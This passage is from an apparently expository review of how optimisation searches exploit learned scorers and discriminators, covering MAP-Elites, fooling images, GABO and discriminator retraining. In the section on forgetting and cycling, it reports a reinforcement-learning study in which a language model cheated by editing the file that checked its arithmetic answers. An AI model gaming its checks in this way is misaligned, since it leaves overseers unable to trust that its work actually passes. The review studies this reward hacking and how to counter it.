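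One paper proves that how much of a grid the search has filled is a poor guide to the severity of the worst remaining exploit. It simulates a grid of 576 cells in which every cell the search visits is repaired. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining exploit still had 62% of the original maximum severity. A designer who has looked through most of an archive and found nothing wrong could therefore still have missed the most serious failure.

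### Can a person pick out the good candidates?

The best argument for a novelty term is that it gives a person varied candidates to choose from. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes using MAP-Elites this way in design, where seeing a range of good solutions can help people be more creative. The search then doesn't have to avoid every exploit, as long as it also finds good candidates and the person can recognise them.

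Under the selection model, the benefit could be large. A person who could see true quality and chose the best of the ten MAP-Elites candidates described earlier would get an expected quality of about 3.0, compared with 2.29 for the highest-scoring candidate. Choosing from the ten highest-scoring candidates overall would do about as well if their errors were independent. In a real evolutionary search, those ten are often close relatives with the same error, so choosing among them gains little. Novelty helps because it makes the candidates less likely to share the same exploit.

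*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) tested a search for varied texts with human readers. It used MAP-Elites to evolve the text of short stories and opinion pieces directly, with a language model rating their quality and sorting them by features such as genre. Readers rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it.

| Method | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| No search, fixed examples in the prompt | 4.13 |
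| MAP-Elites | 3.90 |
| Selection for quality alone | 3.53 |
| No search, shuffled examples in the prompt | 3.50 |

The varied search did better than selection for quality alone, as expected if novelty limits exploitation. But readers gave the highest ratings to texts made without any search. These readers were co-authors and colleagues, not independent raters. Each average also covers only 15 texts with two readers each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

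The human ratings generally rose with the language model's score, but the scorer failed between 0.995 and 1, where this relationship disappeared. A MAP-Elites collection may be less affected because it also keeps lower-scoring texts that are the best in their cells.

But novelty did not make up for a poor scorer. In another test, the program scored opinion pieces by how closely their numerical representations matched that of a topic description. The four versions of this search received average human ratings of 1.3 to 2.3, mostly well below those for searches scored by the language model. The highest-scoring texts were nearly copies of the description.

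A learned model can also overstate how varied a collection is. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) used a network to predict how decks for a card game would perform and which grid cells they belonged in. When the real game engine evaluated the decks, only 44% kept a place in the grid. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) found larger errors for game levels, with only 2.0% of the Mario levels and 0.06% of the mazes belonging in exactly the predicted cell. Many of the others were nearby, so these figures overstate the error. The mismatches may also reflect ordinary prediction error as much as exploitation. Either way, a person choosing from the predicted grid would have seen many wrong labels.

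A person can discard only the exploits they can recognise. A chemist can reject a sulphur chain on sight, but can't tell by looking whether a plausible molecule will act on a protein as predicted. The search may also find nothing but exploits. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on neural networks, Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find the highest-scoring image for each category of an image classifier. The classifier was 99% confident in many of these images, but people could not recognise what they were supposed to show.

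## Does retraining the discriminator during the search help?

Retraining the discriminator on what the search produces can remove an exploit, but the search may then find a different one. Retraining can also make the discriminator reject real improvements. The evidence is mixed and comes from related methods. None of the studies below retrained a GAN's discriminator while evolving latent vectors for that GAN.

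The basic loop has four steps:

1. The search runs until it has a batch of high-scoring candidates.
2. The program labels all of them as fake.
3. It retrains the discriminator on these candidates and on real examples.
4. The search continues, or starts again, with the new discriminator in the fitness function.

Retraining changes what the discriminator compares. If half of its training examples are real and half come from the search, the best possible output for a picture x is

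D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_search(x))

where p_search(x) is the picture's share of the search's finds. The odd picture from the earlier example, with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the data, got 0.999 from a perfect discriminator. If it makes up a tenth of the finds, the best output drops to about 10⁻⁸. But this correction comes only after the search has found the exploit, and it doesn't necessarily extend to different exploits.

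### Fifteen rounds against an evolving search

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), the source of the unrecognisable fooling images described earlier, reports the classic test of this loop, which used image classifiers instead of discriminators. Each image came from a small evolved network, rather than a trained generator, that computed each pixel's colour from its position. The researchers then added the fooling images to the training data as an extra category, trained a new classifier and evolved images against it.

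For handwritten digits, they repeated this until they had 15 classifiers. The first retraining added 6,000 fooling images to the 60,000 digits, and each later one added 1,000. The table gives the classifier's median confidence in the images evolved against it.

| Classifier | Fooling images in its training data | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 99.99% |
| 2nd | 6,000 | 97.42% |
| 4th | 8,000 | 72.52% |
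| 5th | 9,000 | 97.55% |
| 7th | 11,000 | 76.13% |
| 8th | 12,000 | 99.96% |
| 15th | 19,000 | 99.15% |

The fourth and seventh classifiers were harder to fool, but the advantage disappeared at the next retraining. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, because the training data kept the fooling images from every earlier round, and the retrained classifiers did learn to recognise them. Evolution found new images that fooled the retrained classifiers. As with the repaired CLIP scorer, a test on the old images alone would not have shown this.

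The result for photographs was very different. Nguyen and colleagues used ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and retrained the classifier once, with 9,000 fooling images. The classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Using an ensemble lowered confidence much less. When the fitness was the average confidence of three classifiers with different designs, the median was still 65.2% after a slightly shorter search.

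Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better here because evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The improvement also depended on giving the fooling category about seven times as many images as any other. There was only one round, so we can't tell whether the improvement would have lasted. Lower confidence shows only that the classifier became harder to fool, not that the images became more recognisable.

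Studies of language models have had some success with retraining the target scorer itself. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find answers that one reward model rated highly and another rated very low. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected answers and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and ordinary training against the new reward model could run for three times as many steps without visible exploitation. But the attack relies on disagreement between two models, so its failure is only weak evidence that the new model is free of errors that both share.

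*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeatedly retrained a reward model during simulated training, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. Exploitation decreased over the rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and exploitation never disappeared.

### GABO: a critic retrained every four steps

The most informative test of a retrained realism term comes from Yao and colleagues, whose use of a critic as a constraint came up earlier. Their main method, generative adversarial Bayesian optimisation (GABO), searches a latent space on five of its eight tasks and the data itself on the other three. The target score comes from a network trained on a fixed set of examples. After the search, a separate scorer, the oracle, evaluates the chosen designs. Depending on the task, the oracle is an exact function, a simulation, an expert formula or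 a model trained on more data.

The realism term is the critic's score c(z), which depends on the latent vector and not on the finished design. Training the critic raises its average score on the real examples, written c̄, and lowers its average score on the search's designs. Tight limits on the critic's weights stop its score from changing too steeply. The search maximises the Lagrangian introduced earlier, with c̄ as the required level of realism:

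L(z, λ) = S(z) + λ[c(z) − c̄]

The paper reverses the signs and minimises the result. The search runs as follows:

1. The program picks 64 widely spread latent vectors and trains the critic to separate them from the real examples.
2. It chooses λ and gives every design its penalised score, L.
3. It fits a statistical model to all the penalised scores so far, and uses the model to choose 64 new designs that look likely to improve on the best one.
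4. It chooses λ again and scores the new designs.
5. After every fourth batch, it retrains the critic on the latest batch and the real examples.
6. After 32 batches, or 2,048 designs, it returns those with the highest penalised scores.

To choose λ, the program tries 200 values of α between 0 and 1, where λ = α/(1 − α). For each value, it searches random latent vectors for the one where L is closest to flat, as a stand-in for the highest point. It then picks the λ whose L is lowest at the point found for it. This favours a stronger penalty when the point breaks the constraint and a weaker one when it doesn't.

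The algorithm chooses λ using gradients from both the target scorer and the critic, so this step wouldn't work in latent evolution if the scorer returns only a number. It also never rescores old designs, so when it picks the best one, it may compare a design from the third batch with one from the thirtieth using scores from different critics and different values of λ.

### Better choices, not better finds

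Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods, with ten runs each. When each method could submit only one design to the oracle, GABO had the best average rank over the eight tasks, 3.8, while the same Bayesian search without a critic had 8.8. GABO's average score was higher than the plain search's on seven tasks. When each method could submit 128 designs and only the best counted, GABO's average rank was 3.0 and the plain search's was 6.6.

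The results for designing molecules that dissolve in oil show where the gain came from. The table gives average oracle scores, with standard deviations across runs. The best molecule in the training data scored 11.3.

| Search | Critic | Single chosen design | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | None | −52.5 ± 88.8 | 135.3 ± 16.0 |
| Bayesian | Trained once | −55.6 ± 52.1 | 128.0 ± 19.5 |
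| Bayesian | Retrained every four steps | 21.3 ± 33.2 | 122.1 ± 20.6 |
| Gradient | None | −5.4 ± 1.4 | −5.1 ± 1.7 |
| Gradient | Trained once | −1.9 ± 14.9 | 50.2 ± 2.5 |
| Gradient | Retrained every four steps | −68.6 ± 109.8 | 14.1 ± 25.0 |

The plain Bayesian search found excellent molecules, but its top-ranked molecule was usually terrible. In one example, that molecule contained two rings, which the formula penalises. Few training molecules had rings, and the target scorer's typical error was 25.5 on molecules with at least two rings, compared with 4.6 overall. GABO's top-ranked molecule was a long carbon chain with no rings, and its oracle score was 22.1.

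With the retrained critic, the single chosen design was much better, while the best of 128 was slightly worse, though that difference could be chance. The spread of oracle scores over all 2,048 designs was similar with and without the critic. Yao and colleagues conclude that the critic mainly improves the ranking of the designs. If so, searching without the critic, then training one on the resulting designs and using it to pick the best one, might work as well with less compute. They didn't test this.

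The oracle for this task is a formula of the same kind that the genetic algorithm of Nigam and colleagues exploited by generating sulphur chains. The result therefore shows that the search exploited its learned scorer less, but it does not show that the molecules would be useful.

### How much of the gain came from retraining?

In the Bayesian search on this task, all of the discriminator's benefit apparently came from retraining it. A discriminator trained only once did no better than none. It had only learned to recognise the spread-out designs from the first batch, which may have had little in common with the exploits found later.

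The case for retraining is weaker over all eight tasks. Retraining improved the average score of the single chosen design on five tasks and lowered it on three. Yao and colleagues report an average improvement of 67.4%, but most of this comes from the molecule task (138%) and from choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin (322%). The warfarin score rose from −0.27 to 0.60, and the percentage is huge because the starting score is so close to zero. Without retraining, the standard deviation between warfarin runs was 13.7. The median improvement over the eight tasks was about 19%, and the average improvement for the best of 128 designs was zero.

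Retraining also gave no consistent benefit with gradient search, and it made results worse on the molecule task. There, a critic trained once raised the best-of-128 score from −5.1 to 50.2, but a retrained critic raised it only to 14.1. Yao and colleagues suggest that retraining matters little for gradient search because the designs stay clustered in one region, so the critic hardly changes. That may be true on some tasks, but it doesn't explain the 36-point drop on the molecule task.

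It is hard to say which pattern an evolutionary search would follow. Its population tends to cluster, like the designs in the gradient search, but mutation and crossover can carry candidates to new regions. Yao and colleagues ran CMA-ES only without a critic. The single molecule CMA-ES chose scored 5.0 on average, far better than the plain Bayesian search, so there was less exploitation for a critic to prevent.

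Adjusting λ also helped. No fixed weight was best on every task, and all five tested gave a negative average score for the chosen molecule. A fixed λ of 4 came closest to the adaptive version over the eight tasks, with an average rank of 2.4 against 1.9 among the six settings.

The extra running time was moderate when the rest of the search was slow. On the molecule task, the critic and the choice of λ together added 29% to the Bayesian search and 7% to the gradient search. On a simple two-dimensional test function, they added 257% and 680%, respectively. This critic was a small network that took only latent vectors as input. Retraining a large image model takes far longer. The single ImageNet retraining by Nguyen and colleagues took about ten days on one graphics processor of the time.

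### Fooling one discriminator after another

*SecretFan* (Plein, Turcotte and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary version of the loop to generate synthetic tables meant to resemble confidential records, such as loan applications, without copying any of them. It evolves the rows directly, without a latent space. Apart from following the table's format, the only goal is for the discriminator to accept a row as real. Accepted rows join the starting population for the next iteration.

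The first discriminators told real rows from random ones with 96% to 98% accuracy, but evolution still produced rows that they accepted as real. On average, collecting 303 such rows for the smallest table took about 6 iterations and 4 seconds, and collecting 32,581 for the largest took 53 iterations and a little over two hours. The program then trained a new discriminator to separate the accepted rows from the real ones. It was slightly less accurate but could still tell the two apart, which shows that the accepted rows were not yet realistic. Evolution then searched for rows that the new discriminator would also accept.

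Plein and colleagues checked the synthetic rows without the discriminator, by training a prediction model on them and testing it on real rows. For insurance charges, the model explained 75% of the variation, compared with 88% for a model trained on real rows. For school grades, it explained only 27%, compared with 84%. Rows can therefore pass the discriminator while missing much of the relationship between their columns. In the loan table, 2.3% of the synthetic rows matched a real row in everything except whether the loan defaulted.

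Plein and colleagues did not track how similar the synthetic rows were to the real data from round to round, so it isn't clear how much retraining improved them. They stopped retraining once the rows were useful enough for prediction, and measured similarity on the most useful datasets. They used the same prediction test to help choose the datasets and to evaluate them, which probably made the results look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test.

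### Forgetting and cycling

A discriminator trained only on the search's latest outputs may stop rejecting flaws it learned to reject earlier. Suppose a search can exploit its scorer with either blurred pictures or repeated patterns. It starts with blur, then switches to repeated patterns once the discriminator learns to reject blur. The next training batch therefore contains no blurred pictures. If the discriminator then stops penalising blur, the search can return to it, and may alternate between the two flaws indefinitely. GABO could have this problem because its critic trains only on the latest batch, but Yao and colleagues don't report whether it happened.

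The obvious remedy is to keep old finds in the discriminator's training data. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right in the Right Way*, while training language models by reinforcement learning. Their reward multiplies the result of a pass-or-fail test by the discriminator's output, so an answer has to pass the test and look like the example answers. Half the model outputs used to train the discriminator are recent, and the other half are a random sample of everything that has passed the test since training began.

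One experiment used arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. A clean copy of the file, which was not used in the reward, revealed the cheating. When the reward came only from the test, the model soon cheated almost every time. With a KL penalty added, at either of two strengths, the rate was still above 96%. With the discriminator, cheating rose around the 30th training step but quickly fell, and ended at 1%. The share of puzzles solved honestly rose from 20% to about 60%.

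Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. The formula at the start of this section supports this. About 10% of the example answers also cheated. If half of the model's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The pressure against cheating therefore grows as cheating becomes more common. It should disappear when cheating falls to 10%, because both kinds of answer then get 0.5. The actual rate fell well below that, so the real discriminator evidently wasn't ideal, which in this case helped the designer.

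This is some of the best evidence for retraining the discriminator, because the judge was not part of the reward and the exploit was easy to identify. But the experiment didn't include a frozen discriminator or one trained only on recent answers, so we can't tell how much the retraining or the older samples contributed. Multiplying the two scores also mattered. When the reward was their sum, a cheating answer still earned credit for passing the test, and the results on the puzzles were much worse.

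The same study shows how retraining can become unstable. In a story-writing task, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length. The model changed the length of its stories to match, the discriminator adjusted, and story length swung widely. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier, but Damani and colleagues say it did not eliminate the instability.

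### When the discriminator rejects improvements

The retraining loop labels everything the search finds as fake, including any real improvements. Suppose an excellent design has a probability of one in a million in the training data and makes up a tenth of the search's finds. An optimal discriminator would output about 0.00001 for it. An exploit that is equally rare in the data and equally common in the search would get the same output. This is a serious problem in fields such as drug design, where the purpose is to find something better than the existing examples.

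Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their retrained ImageNet classifier on 70 pictures from a website where visitors evolve images by choosing the ones they like. These pictures came from the same kind of pixel-colouring network as the fooling images, but showed recognisable objects. The classifier put 45 of them in the fooling category, although it had never seen pictures like them. It had partly learned to reject a style, which would block good pictures along with exploits. A retrained GAN discriminator could likewise learn to spot small flaws in all of its generator's pictures. Every candidate would then get a low score, and the realism term would no longer help rank them.

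Damani and colleagues pause the discriminator's training whenever it correctly classifies at least 80% of the latest batch. This reduces the risk that it becomes too strong for the generator to learn from, but doesn't help the discriminator distinguish improvements from exploits.

Bukharin and colleagues are more selective about what they treat as bad. They keep only answers on which their two reward models disagree unusually strongly, so a good answer that both rate highly is never labelled bad, but neither is an exploit that both rate highly. *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) instead gives more weight to high-scoring real examples, so that its critic compares new designs with the best existing ones rather than with typical ones. The method works with many kinds of search, including CMA-ES, but the paper's main result is greater variety among the designs, which doesn't show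 that exploitation fell.

People could also check what the search finds before the program labels it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a loop in which a trained agent looks for weaknesses in a reward model and users review the failures before they enter the training data. It warned that the amount of feedback needed could become impractically large even if the method worked. In latent evolution, every round of retraining would need a new set of human judgements, and the search in the digit experiment was still finding new exploits against its fifteenth classifier.
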